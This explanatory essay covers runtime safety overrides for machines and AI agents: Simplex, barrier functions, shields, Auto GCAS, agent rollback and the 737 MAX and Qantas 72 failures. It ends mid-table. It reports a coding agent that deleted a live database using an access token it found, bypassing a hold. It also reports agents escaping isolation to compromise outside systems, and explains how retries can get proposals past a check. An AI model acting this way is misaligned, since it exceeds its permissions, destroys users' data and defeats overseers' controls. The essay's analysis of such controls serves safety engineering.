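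For complicated machines, the backup controller is itself hard to build. In *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022), a paper on self-driving cars, Bansal, Yu, Sha and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet built a backup controller that could do everything driving requires without largely duplicating the software it was supposed to guard. Their own safety layer only has to reach a safe state, not finish the journey.

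The safety layer also has to detect the obstacle, because the braking formula is useful only if the distance to the obstacle is known. The neural networks that detect objects in self-driving cars generally detect and classify an object in a single step, and Bansal and colleagues point out that a classification error can make the network miss the object altogether. Their safety layer uses a simpler, verifiable algorithm that detects obstacles without classifying them.

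### Changing the command as little as possible

A gentler method adjusts the engine's command only as far as safety requires. The designers choose a function h of the state that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the car, leaving out the delay, h = d − v²/2b will do, where d is now the distance left. This is the room that would remain after an emergency stop. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

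dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin h changes and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. If some available command always satisfies the inequality, h is a *control barrier function*. The margin may shrink, but the less of it there is, the more slowly it may do so. With α = 0.5 per second and a margin of 20 m, it may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. With 2 m left, the limit is 1 metre per second, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. A margin that starts out positive therefore never becomes negative.

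For the car, the inequality limits acceleration to b(αh/v − 1). At 20 m/s, with an engine whose requested acceleration never exceeds 2 m/s², the limit is as follows.

| Distance left | Margin h | Ceiling in m/s², α = 0.5 | Ceiling in m/s², α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | no restriction | no restriction |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | no restriction |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | no restriction |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 | 0 |
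| 45 m | 5 m | −4.4 | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

If the engine's command is below the ceiling, the filter changes nothing. A small α makes the car slow down early and gently, while a large one makes the filter intervene later and brake hard. A real design would need extra distance for the 0.4 s delay, as a switch does. If the engine controls several things, such as steering and brakes, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the permitted combination closest to the engine's command.

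The designers have to prove that wherever h is zero or more, at least one permitted command is within the brakes' real limits. The car passes this test because full braking always stops the margin from shrinking. It would have failed if the designers had used the bare distance d as the margin, because d changes at a rate of −v whatever the brakes are doing at that moment, so no command could satisfy the inequality close to the obstacle.

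A good barrier function h can be hard to find for a complicated machine. Some designers therefore start from a known backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and have a computer check during operation whether the manoeuvre would still succeed. *Backup control barrier functions* build on this idea, and *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) presents a closed-form solution for them.

### Restricting the permitted actions

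*Shielding* suits an engine that picks from a list of actions. Before each choice, the shield removes every action that could make recovery impossible. Suppose the car's engine decides every 0.4 s whether to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes respond at once. At 20 m/s, the car needs 51 m to stop if it accelerates for one more step before braking fully, and 48 m if it holds its speed for that step. At 50 m from the obstacle, the shield therefore removes "accelerate" and leaves the other two actions. Below 48 m, it leaves only braking. Some shields instead act after the choice and replace a forbidden action with a permitted one.

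To prepare the lists, designers usually describe the system as a finite number of states and treat the surroundings as an opponent. A state counts as safe if at least one action leads to another safe state whatever the opponent does. The designers must then show that this finite model covers everything the real machine and its surroundings can do, which quickly gets harder as the model grows. If distance and speed can each take a hundred values, the model has ten thousand states, and with six such quantities it has a trillion.

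### Checking a stored recovery plan

Switching, barrier functions and shields all require designers to work out in advance where recovery is possible. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, move most of that work into operation. Their monitor always holds a stored plan, which is a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe. In each cycle:

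1. The engine proposes a command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a full recovery plan that begins with the engine's command.
3. The monitor simulates the plan or, if disturbances could affect the outcome, computes all the states that might result.
4. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
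5. The monitor sends out the next command from the plan it now holds.

For the car, each new plan would be to follow the engine's command for one step and then brake to a standstill. At 60 m this plan passes the check, so the car accelerates as commanded. Once the car is too close, the new plan fails the check and the car carries out the rest of the last plan that passed, which is to brake.

The safety proof is a short induction. If the first stored plan is safe, and the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe one, the system always has a safe plan to follow. This holds even if the engine and the backup controller are wrong, so neither needs verification. The designers still have to prove that the monitor's check is correct and that a safe plan exists at the start, and the check needs an accurate model of the machine.

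The system also has to stay safe after a plan ends, because the monitor then repeats the plan's last command indefinitely. A car's plan can end with the car stopped, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the plans for a group of aircraft with circles that do not cross.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety proof, but the car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states that the engine keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. In practice, a backup controller will sometimes miss a safe plan, which leads to a needless intervention rather than an accident.

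### Handing control back

Phan and colleagues point out that in traditional Simplex, the backup controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. The reactor's latched trip works the same way. Latching suits any machine that can wait in its safe state for an engineer, but is less suited to a delivery robot that has to brake for pedestrians twenty times a day.

Handing back control as soon as the condition for switching has cleared can make control switch rapidly back and forth. Suppose the engine in the braking example held the car's speed during the delay instead of accelerating. The car then has about 3 m to spare. Once it has slowed to about 5.7 m/s, with less than 7 m to go, the monitor's formula would return control to the engine. If the engine still commands acceleration, the monitor has to take over again almost at once.

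Phan and colleagues propose two stricter rules for handing back control. Under the first, the monitor simulates the system with the engine in control for a set number of steps, and hands back control only if it would not have to intervene during that time. Under the second, the monitor waits until the system is a set distance inside the switching boundary. The exact number of steps and distance had little effect on their results. Neither affects safety, provided the monitor never hands back control in a state where it would have to switch again immediately.

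Barrier functions and shields ease their restrictions as the margin grows, so there is no distinct moment when they hand back control. Black-Box Simplex returns control in the first cycle where a plan starting with the engine's command passes the check. All of these rules depend on the machine's state, not the engine's health. An engine that has needed ten overrides in an hour is probably faulty, and there is a good case for counting overrides and moving the machine to its safe state for inspection after a few.

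### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a well-documented override of this kind, protects a human pilot by taking control of an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), ground collisions account for 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16. They typically happen because the pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates too long on a target.

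Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which had to come early enough for the pilot to react. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) report in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that this often led to so many nuisance warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. An automatic system doesn't have to leave time for the pilot to react, so it can wait to act until the pilot could no longer avoid the collision.

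To test whether the aircraft can still recover, the computer repeatedly predicts the path it would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The computer also uses a digital map to build a profile of the highest ground ahead. When the predicted path touches this profile, the system flies the recovery manoeuvre. An early version from the 1980s used a radar altimeter, which measured only the height above the ground directly below and so could not detect a mountain ahead.

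Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. The system stays inactive if trying to prevent a collision might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. Separate software checks the health of parts that have no backup and determines whether a recovery would be safe.

A reactor trip, by contrast, acts when in doubt, because a shut-down reactor is in a safe state, whereas a sudden 5 g climb based on a wrong position could itself cause an accident. When Auto GCAS stands down, a pilot is usually still flying. Replacing the pilot with a decision engine would remove that last safeguard, so the engine's designers could not simply copy Auto GCAS's priorities.

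The pilot can end the recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. *F-16 Reference* recounts that engineers in an earlier test programme first let pilots override the manoeuvre freely, then found that an override of only 0.3 s could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of height. They blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, which made pilots much less likely to spoil the manoeuvre by accident, but still let the pilot pull up harder. The pilot could also switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick or, as NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, records, by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

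In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the pilot could not respond to a cockpit warning or an instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level, pulled up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's magazine, reports that the laboratory's tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would put the probability of failure on demand at no more than about 0.002, with 95 percent confidence. Real emergencies are less orderly than test flights, so the true figure could be higher.

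The system entered service in 2014, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by its co-developer Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026) quotes the head of the company's Israeli arm as saying it has saved at least that many, and adds that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. The US Navy is to begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating its pfd would also require a count of the emergencies in which it failed to act.

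### Results with learned controllers

Pilots rarely fly toward the ground on purpose, so Auto GCAS seldom has to act. A learned controller may constantly run into the limits that trigger an override, especially if the override silently corrected it during training. Phan and colleagues tested this in simulation with an inverted pendulum, a standard problem in which the controller must keep a pole upright. They trained controllers with two common learning algorithms, each for a million time steps.

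In one version of the training, the backup controller replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the learning algorithm received only the replacement. In the other, the algorithm received the unrecoverable command together with a penalty. Each trained controller then ran from the same 1,000 random starting positions for up to 500 steps. The controllers trained without penalties issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties never issued one. An override in the training loop can therefore produce a controller that depends on it, and such a controller would place far more demands on the override than a layer-of-protection analysis is likely to assume.

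Mehmood and colleagues tested their stored-plan check on simulated groups of F-16s controlled by imperfect neural networks. In one scenario, 15 aircraft cross a circle at the same time. Two of the aircraft collide when the networks alone are in control. With the check in place, all 15 stay at least 1,500 feet apart and together fly something like a roundabout.

An override can enforce only the rules its designers wrote down. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car with a faulty planner whose commands were safe in the moment but could ruin the mission by skipping a checkpoint, entering a restricted zone or using up the fuel budget. They tested each method in 108 runs. Without an override, 44 percent of missions succeeded. A Simplex override that guarded only against driving hazards such as collisions detected none of the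 mission faults, and the success rate stayed at 44 percent.

Adding mission rules was not enough either. A monitor that checked the rules against the car's current state had a detection rate of 41 percent and intervened about 30 times per run, but success stayed at 44 percent because the monitor often acted too late. A monitor that applied the rules to the predicted future raised success to 73 percent with only about five interventions per run, and cut violations of the restricted zones from 31 to 15 percent.

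The planner in these runs followed fixed rules, and its faults were inserted deliberately. A smaller trial, with 36 runs per method, used a pretrained neural network to issue the commands. On its own, the network could not handle the mission faults either.

Researchers now propose the same architecture for machines that use large language and vision models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) places a Simplex layer beneath such models, with a verified controller ready to take over. The models help to interpret the scene and plan, but do not control the machine directly. The open problems listed in the paper include writing adequate specifications and ensuring that the simplified description of the world used in the checks is faithful to the real one.

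## Making the limits hold whatever the engine proposes

Engineers would like a safety argument that rests on the harness alone, so they can retrain the engine freely. The layer-of-protection analysis of the chemical reactor did not allow such an argument, because a new version of the engine might create more demands. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues prove that a stricter kind of harness allows one under three conditions.

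### Three conditions for leaving the engine out

Every proposal from the engine must go to a gate, which either passes it to the actuators or starts the fallback, the backup controller's recovery manoeuvre. The engine must have no other route to the actuators. A maintenance port that let the engine write valve positions directly would break this rule. So would a gate that skipped its check whenever the engine reported high confidence, because the engine would then control when the gate applied. The engine may still suggest which actions to consider, because removing actions from a safe list leaves only safe actions.

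The gate must also certify a whole set of actions before each decision, none of which would make recovery impossible. The shield in the braking example does this by removing dangerous actions before the engine chooses.

Finally, the designers must prove beforehand that the fallback keeps the system safe, provided every set up to that point was correct. The proof may leave a small residual risk, η. If all three conditions hold, then over T decisions

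P(accident) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α₁ is an upper limit on the chance that the first set contains a harmful action, and so on. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the engine. To see why, imagine the worst possible engine, which knows the true state of the system and picks a harmful action whenever the set contains one. It can do harm only when the gate has made a mistake, and no other engine can do worse. The limit therefore holds even if someone replaces the engine in the middle of a run. The original Simplex design is a special case, with one proposal at a time and a monitor that knows the exact state.

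A car that decides every 0.4 s makes 9,000 decisions an hour, so a one-in-a-million risk per decision adds up to almost one percent an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making the check itself deterministic. The gate estimates a range that should contain the true state, then uses a fixed calculation to admit only actions that are safe from every state in that range. Apart from η, the only remaining risk is that the true state falls outside the range at some point in the run. The range has to hold for all the measured quantities together. If a designer combines thirteen separate 95 percent intervals with independent errors, all thirteen contain the true values only about 51 percent of the time.

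This guarantee assumes that the gate's equipment works, and the engine's behaviour still affects how often an equipment failure leads to a missed demand. The chemical reactor's trip, with its pfd of 0.01, misses a demand about once in a thousand years if the engine creates one a decade. If the engine creates one every hour, a demand arrives soon after each silent fault, so the trip misses a demand about as often as those faults occur, which is once in fifty years. Retraining the engine doesn't invalidate the proof about the check, but engineers still have to watch the demand rate when they estimate hardware failures. A poor engine also triggers the fallback more often, which reduces production.

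The proof covers only one gate. If one gate controls the reactor's feed and another controls its cooling water, the designers have to redo the proof for the two together.

### Why retries weaken a check

Many gates check each proposal as it arrives rather than certifying a set. For instance, a gate may score the proposal with a learned model or sample possible outcomes in a simulation. If the gate rejects the proposal, the engine tries another. Planners built on language models commonly work this way.

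Suppose such a check wrongly admits 5 percent of unsafe proposals, and that every option the engine is considering happens to be unsafe. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of n proposals is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For ten proposals that is 0.40, and for fifty it is 0.92. The engine can defeat the check just by continuing to propose different things, even if defeating it is not the engine's goal.

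Independent errors make redundant layers safer, because an accident requires every layer to fail, but they make retries more dangerous, because one wrong admission is enough. Suppose a check wrongly admits 5 percent of unsafe proposals. If it makes the same mistake about all ten proposals, perhaps because of a bad sensor reading, ten tries are no more dangerous than one. If its mistakes never coincide, the chance of a wrong admission is 50 percent in ten tries and 100 percent in twenty. Designers who don't know how the errors are related can plan for that worst case by allowing at most ten tries per decision and tightening the check's error rate to 0.5 percent, which keeps the total chance at or below 5 percent. That is still far too high for most hazards, which is the practical argument for certifying a set by calculation.

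### When the monitor cannot tell two situations apart

A gate can certify only what its sensor readings can establish. The car in the braking example needs about 51 m to stop on a dry road and 80 m on a wet one. At 80 m from the obstacle, it must brake at once if the road is wet but could continue for almost 30 m if the road is dry. If the sensor readings are the same on both roads, the monitor has to respond the same way on both.

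Wan and colleagues turn this into a limit on every possible monitor:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the monitor lets the car carry on when the road is wet, and β is the chance that it refuses when the road is dry. δ measures how differently the two roads affect the readings, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the monitor can always tell them apart). On the dry road, the monitor lets the car carry on with probability 1 − β. Only a difference in the readings can change this probability, and it can lower it by at most δ on the wet road, so α is at least 1 − β − δ.

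If δ is 0 and the designers accept one dangerous error in a hundred, the monitor must refuse at least 99 percent of the time on dry roads. If δ is 0.3, it must still refuse at least 69 percent of the time. More computing power does not help, and neither do more readings from a sensor that responds identically to both roads.

A car can still be safe under this limit. Its designers may be able to rule out wet roads in advance, as they could for a vehicle that never leaves a warehouse. Otherwise, they can restrict the decision engine to actions that are safe on both wet and dry roads, such as driving slowly enough to stop on either. If no proposed action is safe on both, the backup controller takes over. A sensor that detects wheel slip would let the monitor permit more actions on dry roads, so designers who already follow these rules would add better sensors to improve performance, not safety.

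### Corrupted measurements and borrowed perception

Engineers can estimate the rate of random errors, but not of deliberate ones. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studied a mobile-phone network in which a learned controller shifts load between cells and a verified fallback takes over before a cell overloads. The monitor gets some of its measurements from customers' phones, which an attacker may own, and others from counters inside the base stations, which are much harder to influence.

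If one of three thermometers in the same vessel gives a false reading, a monitor can identify it because the other two agree. With only two thermometers, the monitor can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading is wrong. The central result generalizes this example to an attacker who may control q channels. The channels left after removing any 2q must still determine the system's state. Without noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that overrides the engine only when the system is really approaching danger. The channels need to determine only what matters for safety, which can be much easier than reconstructing the network's full state.

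Al-Eryani simulated six cells with six phone-derived channels. With two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel. A third let it tolerate corruption of all six, because the three counters determined the state on their own. Two neighbouring counters did better than two at opposite sides of the network, so designers should calculate the effect of each position rather than guess. These figures come from one small simulated network, but it follows from the mathematics that tolerance jumps once the trusted sensors can determine the state on their own.

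A monitor with too few trusted channels to determine the system's state can still protect it by checking every state that fits the readings and intervening if any of them is dangerous. In a simulation where a load of 1 meant overload, this kept the peak load at 0.58. A monitor that used only one plausible state never intervened, and the load reached 52.9. However, an attacker can trigger the intervention at will, so the network stays safe but loses service.

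Relying on the engine's own perception creates a similar problem without any attacker. Suppose a car's monitor gets the distance to an obstacle from the engine's vision network. If the network misses the obstacle, the monitor's calculation will be correct for an empty road, and it may approve a collision. The monitor is also no longer independent of the engine. Retraining the vision network changes what the monitor will certify, so engineers would have to repeat the safety argument for each version. The separate obstacle detector that Bansal and colleagues gave their safety layer avoids both problems.

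Engines that rely on the same data cannot catch errors in that data by checking one another. Al-Eryani built a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports agreed, then fed the agents corrupted measurements. Each agent accurately reported the measurements it received, and no score fell below 0.48, even as the load went far beyond its limit. When a single agent was wrong on its own, its score dropped to 0.02 and the monitor easily caught it.

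### A safe state for software agents

A *software agent* is a decision engine, usually built on a language model, that acts by calling tools. These are programs that can send messages, move money or change servers. Stopping the agent is often easy, but that doesn't undo the messages it has sent or the payments it has made. In a useful safe state, the agent can make no new changes, unfinished changes stay on hold, and people can reverse recent ones. Designers have to prepare for this before the agent starts work.

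In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for the cloud provider Railway, explains that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which carried them out immediately, so the no-bypass condition did not hold. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour hold to both routes.

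The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold permissions. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment within it. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted the live database, whatever the agent had decided. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies issued guidance on adopting such agents. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* summarises the guidance as recommending strict privilege controls, isolation, and human approval for high-impact actions.

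It is much harder to show that a software agent has no route around its safety layer than to show the same for a reactor. An inspector can trace a reactor's cables, but for an agent on a general-purpose computer, the inspector must account for every key and connection the agent can reach, including those its designers have forgotten. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, broke out to the open internet. Some 700 of them compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone judging a safety case for a capable agent should ask for evidence of isolation before examining the more sophisticated parts of the harness.

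### Rules, delays and recovery

Behind the permissions, designers can put fixed rules that check each tool call before it runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such system, Progent, which can narrow an agent's privileges automatically but needs approval to widen them. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same call every time, so an agent can't get a blocked call through by repeating it. The rules must still permit no harmful calls, so a list of narrowly described permitted calls is safer than a list of forbidden words. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking a bad action can also raise task success, because the action would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to complete.

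How tight the rules on a call should be depends on whether people can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Sending a message to a customer fails the last requirement, even if the agent deletes the message a second later.

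| Action | Before it becomes final | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a database | Hold the deletion for 48 hours | Restore a backup that the agent cannot delete |
| Change a server's settings | Stage the change for review | Restore the old settings, if nobody has changed them since |
| Pay a supplier | Queue the payment for approval | Ask for the money back |
| Send a message | Queue it for a few minutes | Send a correction |

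In the last two rows, the harm can at best be compensated, so the protection has to come before the action. A delay helps only if someone reviews the pending action before it ends. A 48-hour hold that begins on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone has noticed. The agent must also be unable to shorten the hold, just as the reactor's engine must be unable to reset the trip.

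Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes by reversibility. Of the 203 that do more than read, their draft labels put 115 in the most severe class, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. These labels involve a lot of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

They then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the rules would have paused all 29 for approval. A simpler rule that paused every call that changes something would have caught 18. The full rules caught the other 11 because they treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. Since the runs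 were replayed, the test cannot show how people would have answered those requests.

Recovery can do damage of its own. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased what a colleague had written afterwards. Merging the versions kept both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. An agent returned to an earlier checkpoint may also have no record of having paid a bill, and pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes systems that guard against this by logging every effect that has already left the system. Such precautions are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and that reversal of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

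### Where the comparison with machinery weakens

The reactor's designers could write the limit as a number, 100 °C, and measure how close the process was to it. Much of the harm a language model can do can't be measured this way. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) tried to apply runtime control from robotics to models used for small talk, autism therapy at home, and calming distressed pupils in schools. In their design, a second model compares each proposed reply with written constraints and can block it, ask for another or redirect the conversation.

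They point out that the same reply can support one person and hurt another. A conversation can also go wrong gradually, through replies that are each acceptable, so their system judges the whole conversation. They claim no absolute formal guarantee, because the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to put into testable rules. A guarantee that holds whatever the engine proposes requires computing the set of safe actions, which nobody can do without a reliable test for harm. A check that asks for another reply after each rejection may also face the retry problem.

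Designers can make much stronger promises about some of an agent's actions than about others. A bank's computer can enforce "This agent cannot pay more than $500 a day" whatever the agent proposes, but it cannot enforce "This agent will not give bad advice" in the same way. A safety case that treats the two promises alike will overstate the protection.

Stopping can also be harmful. Perez begins with the example of an escalator, where anyone may press the stop button but a sudden halt can throw riders off balance. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies and no working service. It would be safer to finish or reverse the current step and then stop. Process plants shut down in a planned sequence for similar reasons, but their engineers know the sequence in advance. A general-purpose agent may be doing something its designers never considered. It may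 also have started jobs on other machines that keep running after someone stops it.

The law gives designers little help with these details. The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Perez notes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state or who may order the stop. Of forty AI governance instruments in the survey, only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Designers have to settle those questions for each task they give an agent, and test their answers by interrupting the agent at awkward moments.

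## Keeping the override from causing harm

A badly timed stop can ruin a database or throw people off an escalator, and any override can do similar damage. A safety layer with the authority to prevent an accident often has enough to cause one, and a false reading alone may trigger it. On two types of airliner, computers acting on false readings pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

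### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A wing stalls if its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, tended to pitch up as it approached the stall angle. Boeing therefore added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was a handling aid rather than a protection layer, but it could counteract the pilots' inputs.

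The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, but the computer in charge took its signal only from the one on its own side. If the reading passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. This logic relied on pilots using the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time.

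MCAS could move the stabiliser only a limited amount each time it activated, but it could activate any number of times. The cockpit indicator shows the stabiliser's position on a scale of about 17 units, with zero at the full nose-down end. During the first accident flight, one ten-second burst of automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8. At that rate, it would have reached zero during the third unopposed burst. Boeing had also disabled an older safeguard whenever MCAS was active. On other 737s, pulling the control column back cuts off nose-down trim, but MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.

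On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew flipped the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely but did not log that they had used the switches. The Indonesian accident report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, lists that omission and the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors.

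Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS trimmed the nose down more than twenty times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. The captain countered almost every activation with several seconds of nose-up trim and kept the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. In less than a minute the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, while the first officer pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. All 189 people on board died.

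On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*). MCAS was again responding to a false reading. This crew did use the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast and so far out of balance that they could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. The electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

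After the Lion Air crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered only that pilots receive a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order and required new flight control software. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2022) lists three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands after a reset, and the amount of trim it could apply.

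The redesign deals with all three. The FAA, quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, explains that the new software compares both sensors to detect a failed one. If the sensors disagree too much, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. Aviation Today (2020) reports that MCAS can give only one nose-down command per episode of high angle of attack. Pilots can now also overcome MCAS by pulling on the column.

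### Three sensors on Qantas Flight 72

More sensors help only if the logic that combines them is sound. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore towards Perth on 7 October 2008, had three angle-of-attack sensors and three units to process the air data. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, one unit began sending brief false values, probably because it labelled the value of one quantity as another. Some of these values put the angle of attack at 50.6 degrees when it was about 2.3 degrees.

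A common way to combine three readings is to take the middle one, which ignores a single wild value. Airbus did this for most quantities but not for angle of attack. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, so if the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same direction and outvote a correct sensor 1 on the left. The flight control computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, and used the third for comparison:

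1. If sensor 1 or 2 jumped well away from the middle reading, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the discrepancy lasted more than one second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with sensor 3.

The third step let a second spike through if it was present 1.2 seconds after a first short spike started the timer. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees is about 26 degrees, far above the stall angle.

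The stall protection moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the stabiliser, by 4 degrees, and a second function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6 degrees. The captain pulled back at once, but his stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

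The first computer then detected an internal discrepancy and gave up control of the elevators. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, because the computer that had taken over used the same logic.

Some of the designers' limits worked. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only on a reading that stayed high for two seconds, and the computers would have rejected the faulty unit before then. The other function operated only at high speed with the wheels and flaps up. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the same flaw could have caused anything worse, and classed the event as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". The design met its target even though 119 people were hurt. One such event in 28 million flight hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ that the rules allowed for a hazardous failure.

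Airbus removed the 1.2-second step and added a check that rejects an air data unit if its angle-of-attack readings keep oscillating. Before the new software was ready, Airbus gave pilots a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. In December 2008 another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. Its crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the nose did not drop.

A computer fault can also move the elevators without any false sensor reading. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise and lost about 100 feet before the autopilot corrected it. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports 22 minor injuries. Airbus found that one version of the elevator and aileron computer's software left the hardware vulnerable to solar flares, and that in the worst case an elevator movement could overstress the aircraft. Europe's aviation regulator ordered airlines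 to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. This does not count as a spurious override because the published findings do not identify a flight protection as the cause. But a limit on authority that exists only in a computer's software may fail along with that computer.

### Voting trades one error for another

The original MCAS had one channel. In a system with several channels, the number that must agree before it acts affects both how often it misses a real demand and how often it acts when nothing is wrong, as with the chemical reactor's trip. To put the two errors on the same scale, suppose that each channel misses a real demand with probability p = 0.01, calls for action with the same probability when nothing is wrong, and fails independently of the others.

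These probabilities assume that channels err independently, and that each has probability p of missing a hazard and the same probability of acting when there is none. If either of two channels can act alone, the probability of a miss is p² and the probability of a false action is 1 − (1 − p)². If two of three must agree, either error has probability 3p² − 2p³, because at least two channels have to be wrong at once.

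| Channels needed | Misses per 10,000 demands | False actions per 10,000 quiet occasions |
|---|---|---|
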